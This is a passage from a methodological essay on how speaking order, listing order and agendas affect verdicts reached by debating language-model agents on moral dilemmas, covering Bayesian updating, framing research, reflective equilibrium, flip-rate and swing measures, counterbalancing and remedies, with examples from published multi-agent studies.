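The order in which a sensible judge considers cases can still affect what they should believe at a given moment. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, separate two kinds of order effect. An updating effect appears in judgements that people make when they have considered only some of the cases. A genuine ordering effect remains after they have considered all of them. Horne and Livengood argue that an updating effect alone is no reason to call a judgement unreliable,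 because the earlier case may have taught the person something relevant.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose an agent starts out 50% confident that the girlfriend was at fault. One argument triples the odds that she was, and another halves them. If the agent reads the argument against her first, its confidence rises to 75% and then falls to 60%. If it reads the argument for her first, its confidence falls to 33% and then rises to 60%. The order changes the agent's confidence after the first argument but not after both. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) describes this order independence as the implication of Bayesian reasoning that most research on the subject has tested.

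A group that stops early can therefore reach a verdict that depends on the order of the arguments, even if its members update reasonably. If the agent above had to answer after one argument, it would condemn the girlfriend in one order and clear her in the other. This risk applies to the Reddit debates because many of them ended after one round.

Two reasonable orders need not always lead to the same conclusion, because the sequence is sometimes evidence itself. Horne and Livengood mention a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl, which would mean something different in reverse. Similarly, we learn more when an agent concedes a point after reading the objection to it than when it concedes the point beforehand.

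Uncertain evidence can also make the order matter. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for an agent that isn't sure whether some fact e is true:

P(v) = P(v given e) × P(e) + P(v given not e) × P(not e)

Let v be the verdict that the girlfriend was at fault and e the claim that she was using the trip as a threat. Suppose the agent thinks v is 80% likely if e is true and 20% likely if it isn't. One reply leaves the agent 90% sure of e, and the other leaves it 40% sure. If each new figure replaces the old one, the agent ends up 74% sure of v when the 90% reply comes last and 44% sure when the 40% reply does. But this discards what the agent learned from the earlier reply. If the two replies carry fixed amounts of evidence, the agent should combine them, and the order again makes no difference.

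*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* models each question as a small experiment in which people reflect on their own beliefs. Order effects appear when people already think the two questions are related. This is another possible explanation for why judging the girlfriend first would change what someone thinks about the man, but it doesn't follow that both resulting verdicts deserve the same trust.

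Updating is therefore a good defence of an order effect that disappears once every agent has read everything. It is a weaker defence of effects that remain, such as when philosophers endorsed different general principles after judging the same cases in different orders.

### How large an effect has to be

Horne and Livengood also object that perception, memory and deliberate reasoning are sensitive to order. If any sensitivity to order made a judgement untrustworthy, we would have to give up most of what we believe. The second premise therefore needs to specify how much sensitivity makes a judgement untrustworthy.

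In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) proposes such an amendment. A frame is an irrelevant feature of how someone presents a case, such as its wording or order. On her account, a frame determines a judgement if changing only the frame would have changed the judgement, and a moral judgement is unreliable when a frame is sufficiently likely to determine it.

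To estimate how likely framing is to change a moral judgement, Demaree-Cotton compares groups who saw the same cases in different frames. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants first read about a sale to a stranger, 88% thought lying to a friend was worse than lying to a stranger. When they read about the friend first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined 22% of the answers. Across thirty significant effects of order and wording, she finds that about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same on average. She tentatively suggests that this is good enough for initial trust. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unacceptable chance of error was 45%.

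The 22% is a minimum, because people who change in opposite directions cancel out. If the same participants had read the cases in both orders, anywhere from 22% to 46% of them could have changed their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups can't accurately estimate how often frames change people's judgements, so they tested the same people under different frames.

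A simulated deliberation also involves several kinds of order at once. If speaking order, listing order and the order of sub-questions each left 80% of verdicts unchanged, and acted independently, only 51% would be unchanged by all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Demaree-Cotton considers a similar worry about people and replies that nobody had yet studied how frames combine. There is also little research on how they combine in language models.

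Her average also covers many judgements, whereas a researcher usually wants to know about one dilemma. Suppose a group gives the right verdict 80% of the time, except on some dilemmas where the verdict depends on speaking order and is no better than a coin toss.

| Share of dilemmas that the order decides | Chance that a given verdict is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 40% | 68% |
| 100% | 50% |

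If speaking order decides a fifth of the dilemmas, a reader who doesn't know which ones should lower their confidence in each verdict from 80% to 74%. Running a dilemma in both orders shows whether the order changes its verdict. If the verdict changes, the reader should treat it as a coin toss, and if it holds, confidence returns to 80%. A verdict that holds can still be wrong, since a group that always blames the girlfriend would pass this test every time.

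Demaree-Cotton also cites research on framing outside ethics, where the effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes or have a personal stake. She suggests that everyday moral judgements may be steadier than answers to unusual dilemmas. If simulated agents behave similarly, a verdict that changes with speaking order on a hard case is weak evidence about the group's verdicts on clear ones. The change may be a useful sign that the agents' reasons on that dilemma are nearly balanced. A researcher could then distrust that one verdict and keep using the method.

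### Several equilibria

Someone can deny that a good method must always give one answer. The usual example is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls popularised in ethics. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes the method as follows. You begin with your views on a subject, try to organise them under a few principles, and adjust the views and the principles to each other until they fit.

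There may be more than one way to make a person's moral judgments and principles fit together. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) describes someone who holds three views: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters, a bystander may divert the trolley to the side track, and nobody may push the man off the footbridge. The principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing one fits the first and last views but not the one about diverting. The person can give up that view or look for another principle, and each choice could lead to a different coherent position.

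Freivogel measured how often the same starting point can lead to different equilibria in a computer model that balances how well the principles fit the views, how simple and far-reaching the principles are, and how close the views stay to their starting point. Each run used seven abstract sentences and a few randomly generated arguments connecting them. Of 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to a full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those led to only one. The other 23% led to several, because the model breaks ties at random and the choice can change the result. Freivogel expects more ties in realistic cases, which have far more than seven sentences.

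Starting from different views made agreement rarer. Of 2,444 pairs of starting points that each led to a single equilibrium, only 648 reached the same one. The process still brought views closer together, raising the share of pairs with logically compatible views from 7% to 31%. Using a different model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* that a community rarely settles on a small number of equilibria, even when each member is guaranteed to reach one.

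If careful reasoning can lead to several verdicts, a group that reaches different verdicts in different orders isn't necessarily reasoning badly. But this defence supports every verdict the group reaches this way, so a researcher who reports only one of them as the answer has left out part of the result.

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point out that justification depends on a person's epistemic position, meaning the evidence and beliefs available to them. An agent that has read one transcript may therefore be justified in its verdict, but a researcher who has read two transcripts with opposite verdicts needs a reason to prefer either verdict. Freivogel notes that people should re-examine their own equilibrium when they learn that others have reached very different ones, although his model leaves this step out.

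The defence also assumes that the agents have adjusted their views and principles to each other. They have little opportunity to do this in a single round where each agent reads one reply and agrees with it.

### Drawing lots for the first turn

A group may have to decide even when different speaking orders lead to different answers. If two flatmates want the larger room and have equally good claims, a coin toss is a fair way to settle it, even though another toss might have gone the other way. A group could also draw lots for who speaks first and accept the verdict that follows.

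Such a lottery can make a decision fair and give people a reason to abide by it, but it provides no evidence that the verdict is right. In the flatmates' case there is nothing further to find out, because neither has a better claim. But in the Disneyland case the man wants to know whether he did something wrong, and a random draw that put Claude first would give him no reason to feel guilty.

Drawing the speaking order fairly can also give the verdicts very unequal chances. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, privately favour three different verdicts. A and B always adopt the verdict they have just read, and C never does. They speak once each and the majority wins. C's verdict wins whenever C speaks first or second, which happens in four of the six possible orders, and A's and B's verdicts each win in one. A random order therefore gives the most stubborn agent a two-thirds chance of deciding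 the outcome. If the agents represent people with equal claims, drawing one of the three verdicts at random would be fairer.

### The cost to different uses

How much order dependence matters also depends on the simulation's purpose, such as finding the right answer, predicting what people would conclude, or generating arguments.

Order dependence does the most damage when the aim is to find the right answer, because the user then relies on the verdict itself. If the verdict flips when the speakers change places, and the difference remains after all the agents have read all the arguments, the simulation gives no reason to prefer either verdict. The user can still learn that the agents found the case hard to settle.

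Order dependence isn't necessarily a flaw in a simulation meant to predict people, because people's moral judgements also depend on order. A simulation unaffected by order could be a poor guide to what a jury or focus group would decide. Its order effects need to resemble people's, and models differ too much for all of them to meet that standard. Reading a verdict made GPT-4.1 much more likely to give the same one in the same round, but made DeepSeek-V3.2 less likely to, so at most one of them can resemble a given human panel in this respect. Sachdeva and van Nuenen note that companies already sell simulated focus groups. If a customer doesn't know who will speak first in a real group, a forecast of the share of panels that would blame the girlfriend is more useful than one panel's verdict.

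Order dependence does little harm when the goal is to generate arguments, and it may even help. An argument's quality doesn't depend on which agent produced it or when, and running the agents in several orders may produce more arguments. However, some arguments may never appear. If the first agent blames the girlfriend and the others agree at once, the debate may end before anyone has made a case for her. The number of agents that repeat an argument is not evidence of its quality.

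These uses are easy to mix up. If an advice service presents the group's verdict as a ruling on who was at fault, users will probably treat it as the right answer, even if the designers built the system to suggest arguments.

### An agent that learns and an agent that copies

Suppose an agent would blame the girlfriend if asked alone. Instead it speaks second, after reading another agent's argument that telling a partner what you can't live without can be honest, and that this differs from threatening to leave in order to get your way. The agent realises that it had treated every ultimatum as a threat, and decides that neither person was at fault. If it had spoken first, it would have blamed the girlfriend in round one, read the argument, and changed its verdict in round two. The order affects when the agent changes its mind but not its final verdict, so it doesn't count against that verdict.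 If the researchers had stopped after one round, the two orders would have produced different results, but only because the deliberation ended too early.

This depends on the agent being as open to the argument after committing to a verdict as before, and some models aren't. GPT-4.1 showed strong inertia in the Reddit debates, and an argument that persuades such an agent when the agent speaks second might fail when it speaks first. The agent would then have read the same arguments in both orders and reached different verdicts. That is a genuine ordering effect, and it counts against the verdict even though the agent was persuaded in one of the orders.

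Suppose another agent adopts "neither at fault" only because the previous agent said so. It would have blamed the girlfriend if the previous agent had, so its agreement is no evidence about whether she is at fault, and order dependence counts fully against its verdict. Copying can be reasonable if the earlier speaker is known to be more reliable, but the group should still count that speaker's judgement only once.

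When two agents write similar replies, comparing the values they appeal to doesn't help much in telling whether the second agent was persuaded or copied the first. In the Reddit debates, the value labels of agents that agreed overlapped by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on average. When the labelling model labelled the same replies twice, its two sets of labels overlapped by only 0.64, and its overlap with a human's labels was 0.53. The labels of two agents that agree are therefore almost as similar as two labellings of one reply, and this would be true in either case.

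A new case might show whether an agent accepted an argument or only copied a verdict. A researcher could start a new discussion with a copy of each agent, give it the agent's final reply from the Disneyland debate, and ask about a woman who says she will leave unless her partner moves to another city. An agent that accepted the argument about ultimatums should ask whether the woman is being honest about what she needs or using a threat. An agent that only copied the verdict would not have that argument to apply, but its final reply may now supply one, so the researcher should compare both agents with a copy that never took part in the debate.

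## Measuring how far order moves a verdict, and reducing it

Two debates about the same dilemma can reach different verdicts because of speaking order or by chance, so separating these causes takes two measures.

The order swing applies to one dilemma. It is the highest probability of a verdict across the orders tried, minus the lowest:

swing(v) = max P(v | r) − min P(v | r)

Here r is the speaking order, which varies while the agents, instructions and dilemma stay fixed. If the Disneyland group blames the girlfriend in 80% of debates under one order, 55% under another and 30% under a third, the swing is 50 percentage points.

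The flip rate is the share of dilemmas in a collection on which two runs reach different verdicts. Runs in the same order can differ only by chance, while runs in different orders can also differ because of the order.

### Subtracting chance

Suppose a group blames the girlfriend with probability p₁ under one order and p₂ under another, and otherwise clears her. If it debates once under each order, the two verdicts differ with probability

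p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Two debates under the same order reach different verdicts with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) for the first order and 2p₂(1 − p₂) for the second. The average of these is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). Subtracting it from the probability that verdicts differ between orders leaves p₁² − 2p₁p₂ + p₂², or (p₁ − p₂)².

If a debate reaches a given verdict with probability 0.8 in one speaking order and 0.3 in the other, two debates in different orders disagree 62% of the time. Two debates in the same order disagree 32% of the time in the first order and 42% in the second, an average of 37%. The excess is 25 percentage points, or 0.25, which is the square of the 0.5 difference between the two probabilities.

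| p₁ | p₂ | Verdicts differ, different orders | Verdicts differ, same order (average) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 62% | 37% | 25 points |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 42% | 33% | 9 points |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 42% | 42% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 point |

The excess separates the two cases in which the raw flip rate is 42%. A 10-point swing adds only one point of disagreement, so small effects are hard to see in this measure, but the square root of the excess gives the size of the swing. With more than two possible verdicts, as in the Reddit debates, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences in each verdict's probability.

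Verdicts can change often by chance. GPT-4.1's opening verdicts in the synchronous Reddit debates differed from its solo verdicts on about one dilemma in seven, and Claude's differed more often. Part of that gap may come from the different instructions given to solo and debating agents. Even so, a 20% flip rate between two speaking orders would be weak evidence of an order effect unless each order was also repeated to measure how often verdicts change by chance.

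### How many debates this takes

To detect a difference between two orders on one dilemma, a researcher needs roughly this many debates per order:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Telling 0.8 from 0.6 takes about 80 debates per order, 0.8 from 0.3 about 12, and 0.8 from 0.7 about 290.

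Three agents can speak in six orders, so running 80 debates in each order requires 480 debates per dilemma. Five agents can speak in 120 orders, which requires 9,600. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran more than 30,000 debates in all, which would be enough for about 62 dilemmas at 480 debates each.

The swing is also biased upward, because it compares the highest estimate with the lowest. Suppose order has no effect and the group blames the girlfriend 70% of the time under all six orders. With 80 debates per order, the six estimates will still differ by chance, and the gap between the highest and lowest will average about 13 points. To account for this, the researcher can shuffle the order labels among the 480 results many times, recalculate the swing each time, and check whether the real swing is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

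Measuring the typical effect over many dilemmas takes far fewer debates per dilemma. Running two debates under each of two orders on 1,000 dilemmas makes 4,000 debates. Each dilemma supplies four comparisons between orders and two within an order, and the researcher subtracts the average rate of disagreement within orders from the average rate between them. If order had no effect and every verdict were a coin toss, this difference would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. A difference of three points, equivalent to a typical swing of about 17 points in the probability of a verdict, would therefore be just over two standard errors from zero. The design can't identify which dilemmas produced the difference.

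### Average shifts and single dilemmas

Many studies report how the overall share of a verdict changes with order, but opposite changes on individual dilemmas can cancel out in that figure. If a new order raises the probability of blame by 50 percentage points on half the dilemmas and lowers it by 50 on the other half, the average shift is zero, but the excess flip rate is 25 points.

As in the car-sale experiment, an average shift sets a lower limit on the number of changed answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) describes 19 model configurations answering questions about healthcare decisions, either in one continuing conversation or in separate ones. When asked to allocate care between two patients, the models chose random allocation 83% of the time in the continuing conversation and 64% of the time in separate ones. If we pair each answer in one format with an answer in the other,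 at least 19% of the pairs must differ, and as many as 53% could. The researchers conclude that the format doesn't create or inflate their main patterns, which can be true of the totals even if many individual answers changed.

Most published designs can't measure the flip rate beyond chance. Each Reddit debate ran once, and Bandaru and colleagues compared average attitudes across speaking orders. Xu and colleagues came closer by removing most of the randomness and asking the same questions in both orders, but they averaged the results for each pairing of models and question collection before comparing the orders.

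Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, counted how often verdicts on individual dilemmas flipped when they changed how they asked for the verdict. One change was to have the model explain itself before giving its verdict instead of afterwards. Models that explained first were less likely to put all the blame on one party. A group's verdicts may therefore depend on whether each agent states its verdict at the top or the bottom of its reply, and rearranging the speakers would not reveal this.

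### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means running every order, or a balanced subset of orders, equally often. With three agents, a researcher can often run all six orders. With five, a Latin square reduces the 120 orders to five, in which each agent takes each position once. For agents A, B and C, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB form a Latin square.

A Latin square balances positions, but the effect of a position may depend on who speaks just before or after. For example, in the group from the discussion of lotteries, A and B always adopt the verdict they have just read, while C always keeps its own. Each agent speaks once, and the majority verdict wins.

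| Orders run | A's verdict wins | B's verdict wins | C's verdict wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| BAC, ACB, CBA | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| All six | 17% | 17% | 67% |

Both squares put every agent in every position once. Although A and B behave identically, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB make A look influential and B powerless, because B speaks directly after A in two of them and A never speaks directly after B.

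The Reddit debates would have had the same gap if they had used only the order GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini and its two rotations. GPT-4.1 would then have spoken directly after Gemini in every round except when it opened the debate, and the study would have missed that GPT-4.1 revised its verdict much more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

Some Latin squares also balance who follows whom. With four agents, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put every agent directly after every other agent exactly once. Three agents need all six orders for this balance, and five agents need ten. But each agent opens only once in the four-agent design, so the results can't show whether an opener's influence depends on who speaks second. In the Reddit debates, GPT-4.1's influence as opener did depend on where Claude spoke.

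### Remedies

Each remedy removes a particular source of order dependence and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Private first answers | Other speakers' influence on the opening verdicts | Order effects in the discussion that follows |
| Simultaneous rounds | Speaking order within a round | The order in which software lists the replies, and the pull of earlier rounds |
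| Shuffled listing | A lasting advantage for one agent or option | The dependence of each verdict on the order drawn |
| Counterbalanced runs, with the spread reported | Dependence of the average on one chosen order | The order effect itself, which readers can now see |
| Prompts against conformity | Some copying | Copying that the prompt doesn't prevent, plus any stubbornness it adds |
| An agenda fixed beforehand | Choices the moderator makes during the discussion | The effect of the agenda chosen |
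| Several agendas | Reliance on a single agenda | Conflicting verdicts, if the agendas disagree |

### Private votes in the Moral Machine study

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five different models 1,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one group or another. The dilemmas follow the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people worldwide. Each model first voted and gave its reasons privately. If the votes were not unanimous, the models read one another's replies and debated in turn for up to five rounds.

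All five models agreed in the private vote on 364 dilemmas, so speaking order had no chance to affect those verdicts. The rate of agreement varied by type of dilemma. The paper's percentages for each type add up to 100%, which suggests that they are shares of the 364 and not, as the text describes them, agreement rates within each type. If so, the models agreed at once on about 63% of the dilemmas about saving more people or fewer, but on only about 21% of those about age. Researchers can therefore use private votes to limit repeated runs to the dilemmas where order could matter.

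After debate, the models agreed on 947 of the 1,000 dilemmas. The odds of changing its vote were about 27 times as high for an agent that started in the minority as for one that started in the majority, controlling for model, dilemma type and message length. Voting privately first therefore did not protect agents' answers from influence once the discussion began.

The study doesn't show how much speaking order mattered in those debates, because Todorov and colleagues didn't compare one order with another. They randomised the order to prevent a first-mover advantage, but they describe it as reshuffled every round in one place, reshuffled for each dilemma in another, and fixed in a third. They recorded every turn, so a reanalysis could check whether agents who spoke early won more often.

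A researcher could also use the majority of the private votes as the verdict, and with five agents and two options there is always a majority. Speaking order can't affect that verdict, but the agents learn nothing from one another. In this study, skipping the discussion would have brought the verdicts closer to people's. Todorov and colleagues summarised preferences with nine numbers, each measuring how much one attribute, such as being human rather than animal, changes the chance that the car spares someone. The average distance from the human figures was 0.209 for the private votes and 0.315 for the group decisions. However, the human figures come from people answering alone, so they don't show what people would have decided after a debate.

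### Simultaneous rounds and shuffling

Simultaneous rounds remove speaking order within a round, although the listing effects described earlier remain. They can also make agreement harder. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen paired Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with each of their three main models in synchronous debates, 28 to 31% of the debates ended without consensus. With the larger 70B version, 8 to 15% did. The small model changed its verdict in 45% of debates, more than any other model they tested, so a failure to change verdicts was not the cause. Two agents that answer at once may each adopt the other's verdict and still disagree. In a round-robin debate, the second agent would have read the first agent's new verdict before answering.

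Shuffling takes fewer runs than counterbalancing, but it makes an order effect look like randomness. Suppose a group blames the girlfriend 80% of the time under one order and 30% under another. If the software picks one of the two orders at random for each debate, the group blames her 55% of the time, and two debates disagree 49.5% of the time, compared with 37% for two debates in the same order, averaged over the two orders. Shuffling stops the researcher from favouring one order, but makes individual verdicts less repeatable. If the researcher doesn't record which order each debate used, nobody can later separate the effect of order from chance.

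A few random draws also rarely give a balanced set of orders. If a researcher draws an order at random for each of six debates among three agents, the chance that every order appears exactly once is 1.5%. Wasson and colleagues call presenting both listing orders standard practice for reducing order effects. In their results, the two orders rarely gave the same ranking of moral principles, so researchers should also report each order separately.

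### Prompts against conformity

Agents in the Reddit debates already had an instruction to change their verdict if necessary, but not solely for the sake of consensus. With that instruction in place, GPT-4.1 had an odds ratio of 9.20 for repeating a verdict from the current round. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tried other wordings only in synchronous debates, where agents have no current-round verdict to copy.

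The content of replies was easier to change than how the agents responded to each other. Asking the models to emphasise empathy raised the share of replies that appealed to it from 24–31% to 38–49%, depending on the model and its opponent, but the number of rounds and the rate of changed verdicts stayed largely the same.

A prompt can also have an effect that has little to do with what it asks for. Besides their agreeableness prompts, Xu and colleagues tested prompts for high and low extraversion, and both kinds reduced the influence of the side that received them by 3 to 4 points. A study of an anti-conformity prompt therefore needs a control group that receives a prompt of similar length that doesn't mention conformity. Otherwise the researcher can't tell whether the agents followed the instruction or only reacted to having an extra one.

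### Fixing the agenda or running several

Fixing the agenda before the discussion prevents a moderator from calling the vote when a favoured option is ahead. The chosen agenda can still decide the outcome, so a researcher should also test other agendas.

This check can take little extra computation. If each agent privately ranks the three Disneyland verdicts, the researcher can work out the winner under all three agendas without running another debate. If the winner is the same under all three, the agenda made no difference to sincere voters. Otherwise, the rankings form a cycle, which the researcher should report instead of a winner. Private answers to the sub-questions p, q and r allow the same calculation for all six orders.

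Such calculations cover the effect of the voting rule but not any influence that an earlier vote has on a later one when both are in the transcript. To measure that influence, a researcher can ask each sub-question in a fresh conversation and compare the answers with those from a continuing one, as the healthcare study did. The 19-point difference in random allocation is a reason to make this comparison, but it doesn't measure an order swing because the study didn't reverse the sequence of questions.

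### Comparing order with the effect of discussion

An order swing is easier to judge when compared with the change that discussion itself causes. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) measured that change in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* by having two or three copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas for six rounds. Each agent then privately rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for a greater benefit. The researchers compared these ratings with those of the same model working alone, and repeated each trial three times.

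Across six models, discussion made agents more willing to accept the moral violation. The effect came from personal dilemmas, in which someone harms another person directly, for instance by pushing one person to save five. In these dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8 (a log-odds shift of 0.594), which would raise a 30% chance of rating the act 5 or higher to 44%. Discussion made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch. For individual models, the multiplier ranged from 1.8 for GPT-4.1, whose shift was significant only in groups of three, to 5.2 for Gemma 3.

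In one published discussion, a wartime doctor will experiment on both of a parent's children unless the parent chooses one. The first agent rated choosing a child at 2, and its partner replied with 3. The ratings then rose to 4, 5 and 6 over the remaining turns, although neither agent had added any facts about the case. One agent gave a 7 in private afterwards.

The agents in these groups are copies of one model, so swapping the speakers would change only their labels. The first reply can still influence the rest, so two groups whose opening replies differed by chance could end up with different ratings. The solo agents answered only once. A model that reconsidered its own answer six times might also have changed its rating, so the comparison doesn't establish that the change came from discussion with other agents.

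The 1.8 is not comparable with GPT-4.1's ratio of 9.20, because the first describes a private rating after six rounds and the second describes the influence of one verdict on the next reply. A fair comparison needs the same questions and the same scale, and Xu and colleagues provide one for factual questions. Groups beat the stronger model working alone by 4.1 points of accuracy when that model spoke last and by 6.5 when it spoke first. The difference between the orders, 2.3 points after rounding, was between a third and three fifths of the gain from discussion.

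For moral questions, the Reddit debates come closest. In the synchronous debates, about 63% of opening verdicts blamed the other party, averaged over the three models. In the three-agent debates with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, the verdict blamed the other party in more than 70% of cases, but the tilt disappeared when Claude spoke second. A researcher who ran only one of those orders could have reached a different conclusion about how discussion affects the verdict.

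In an invented example, agents blame the girlfriend in 40% of private answers, and groups blame her in 45% to 75% of debates, depending on the order, with an average of 60%. A study using one order could report that discussion raised blame by 5 percentage points, and a study using another could report 35. Reporting the private answers, the average over orders and the range would let readers see the effects of both discussion and order.

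### Averages that match no deliberation

An average over orders may describe a group that never existed, as the averaged moral rankings did. This objection is strongest when a researcher averages the parts of a verdict separately. In the earlier example, three agents vote on whether the girlfriend broke a duty (p), whether the duty outweighs the benefit (q), and whether she did wrong (r), where r follows from p and q together. Across the six orders, the group accepts p four times, q four times and r twice. The most common answers are therefore p, q and not-r, which contradict each other. No order produced that combination, because earlier answers bind later ones, which kept every run consistent.

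The objection has less force against an average of complete verdicts. Suppose a group blames the girlfriend in 80% of debates under one order and 30% under another. The average, 55%, is the probability that the group blames her when the order is chosen at random, even though neither order gives that rate. Anyone can check it by drawing orders at random and running debates. Because the average describes the whole procedure, it suits the focus-group forecasts mentioned earlier.

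The average blame rate across speaking orders doesn't measure a group's confidence. A group whose verdict depends on order can have the same average as one that blames the person being judged in 55% of debates under every order. In the second group, the agents are undecided and order has no effect. Researchers need to report the results for each order separately to distinguish the two.

A researcher who must give one answer can therefore use the average only when the same verdict is more common under every order. If the group blames the girlfriend in 70% of debates under one order and 85% under another, order affects how often it blames her but not which verdict is more common. With 80% and 30%, the average still favours blaming her, but the more common verdict depends on the speaking order. The man who asked should receive both figures and the order that produced each.
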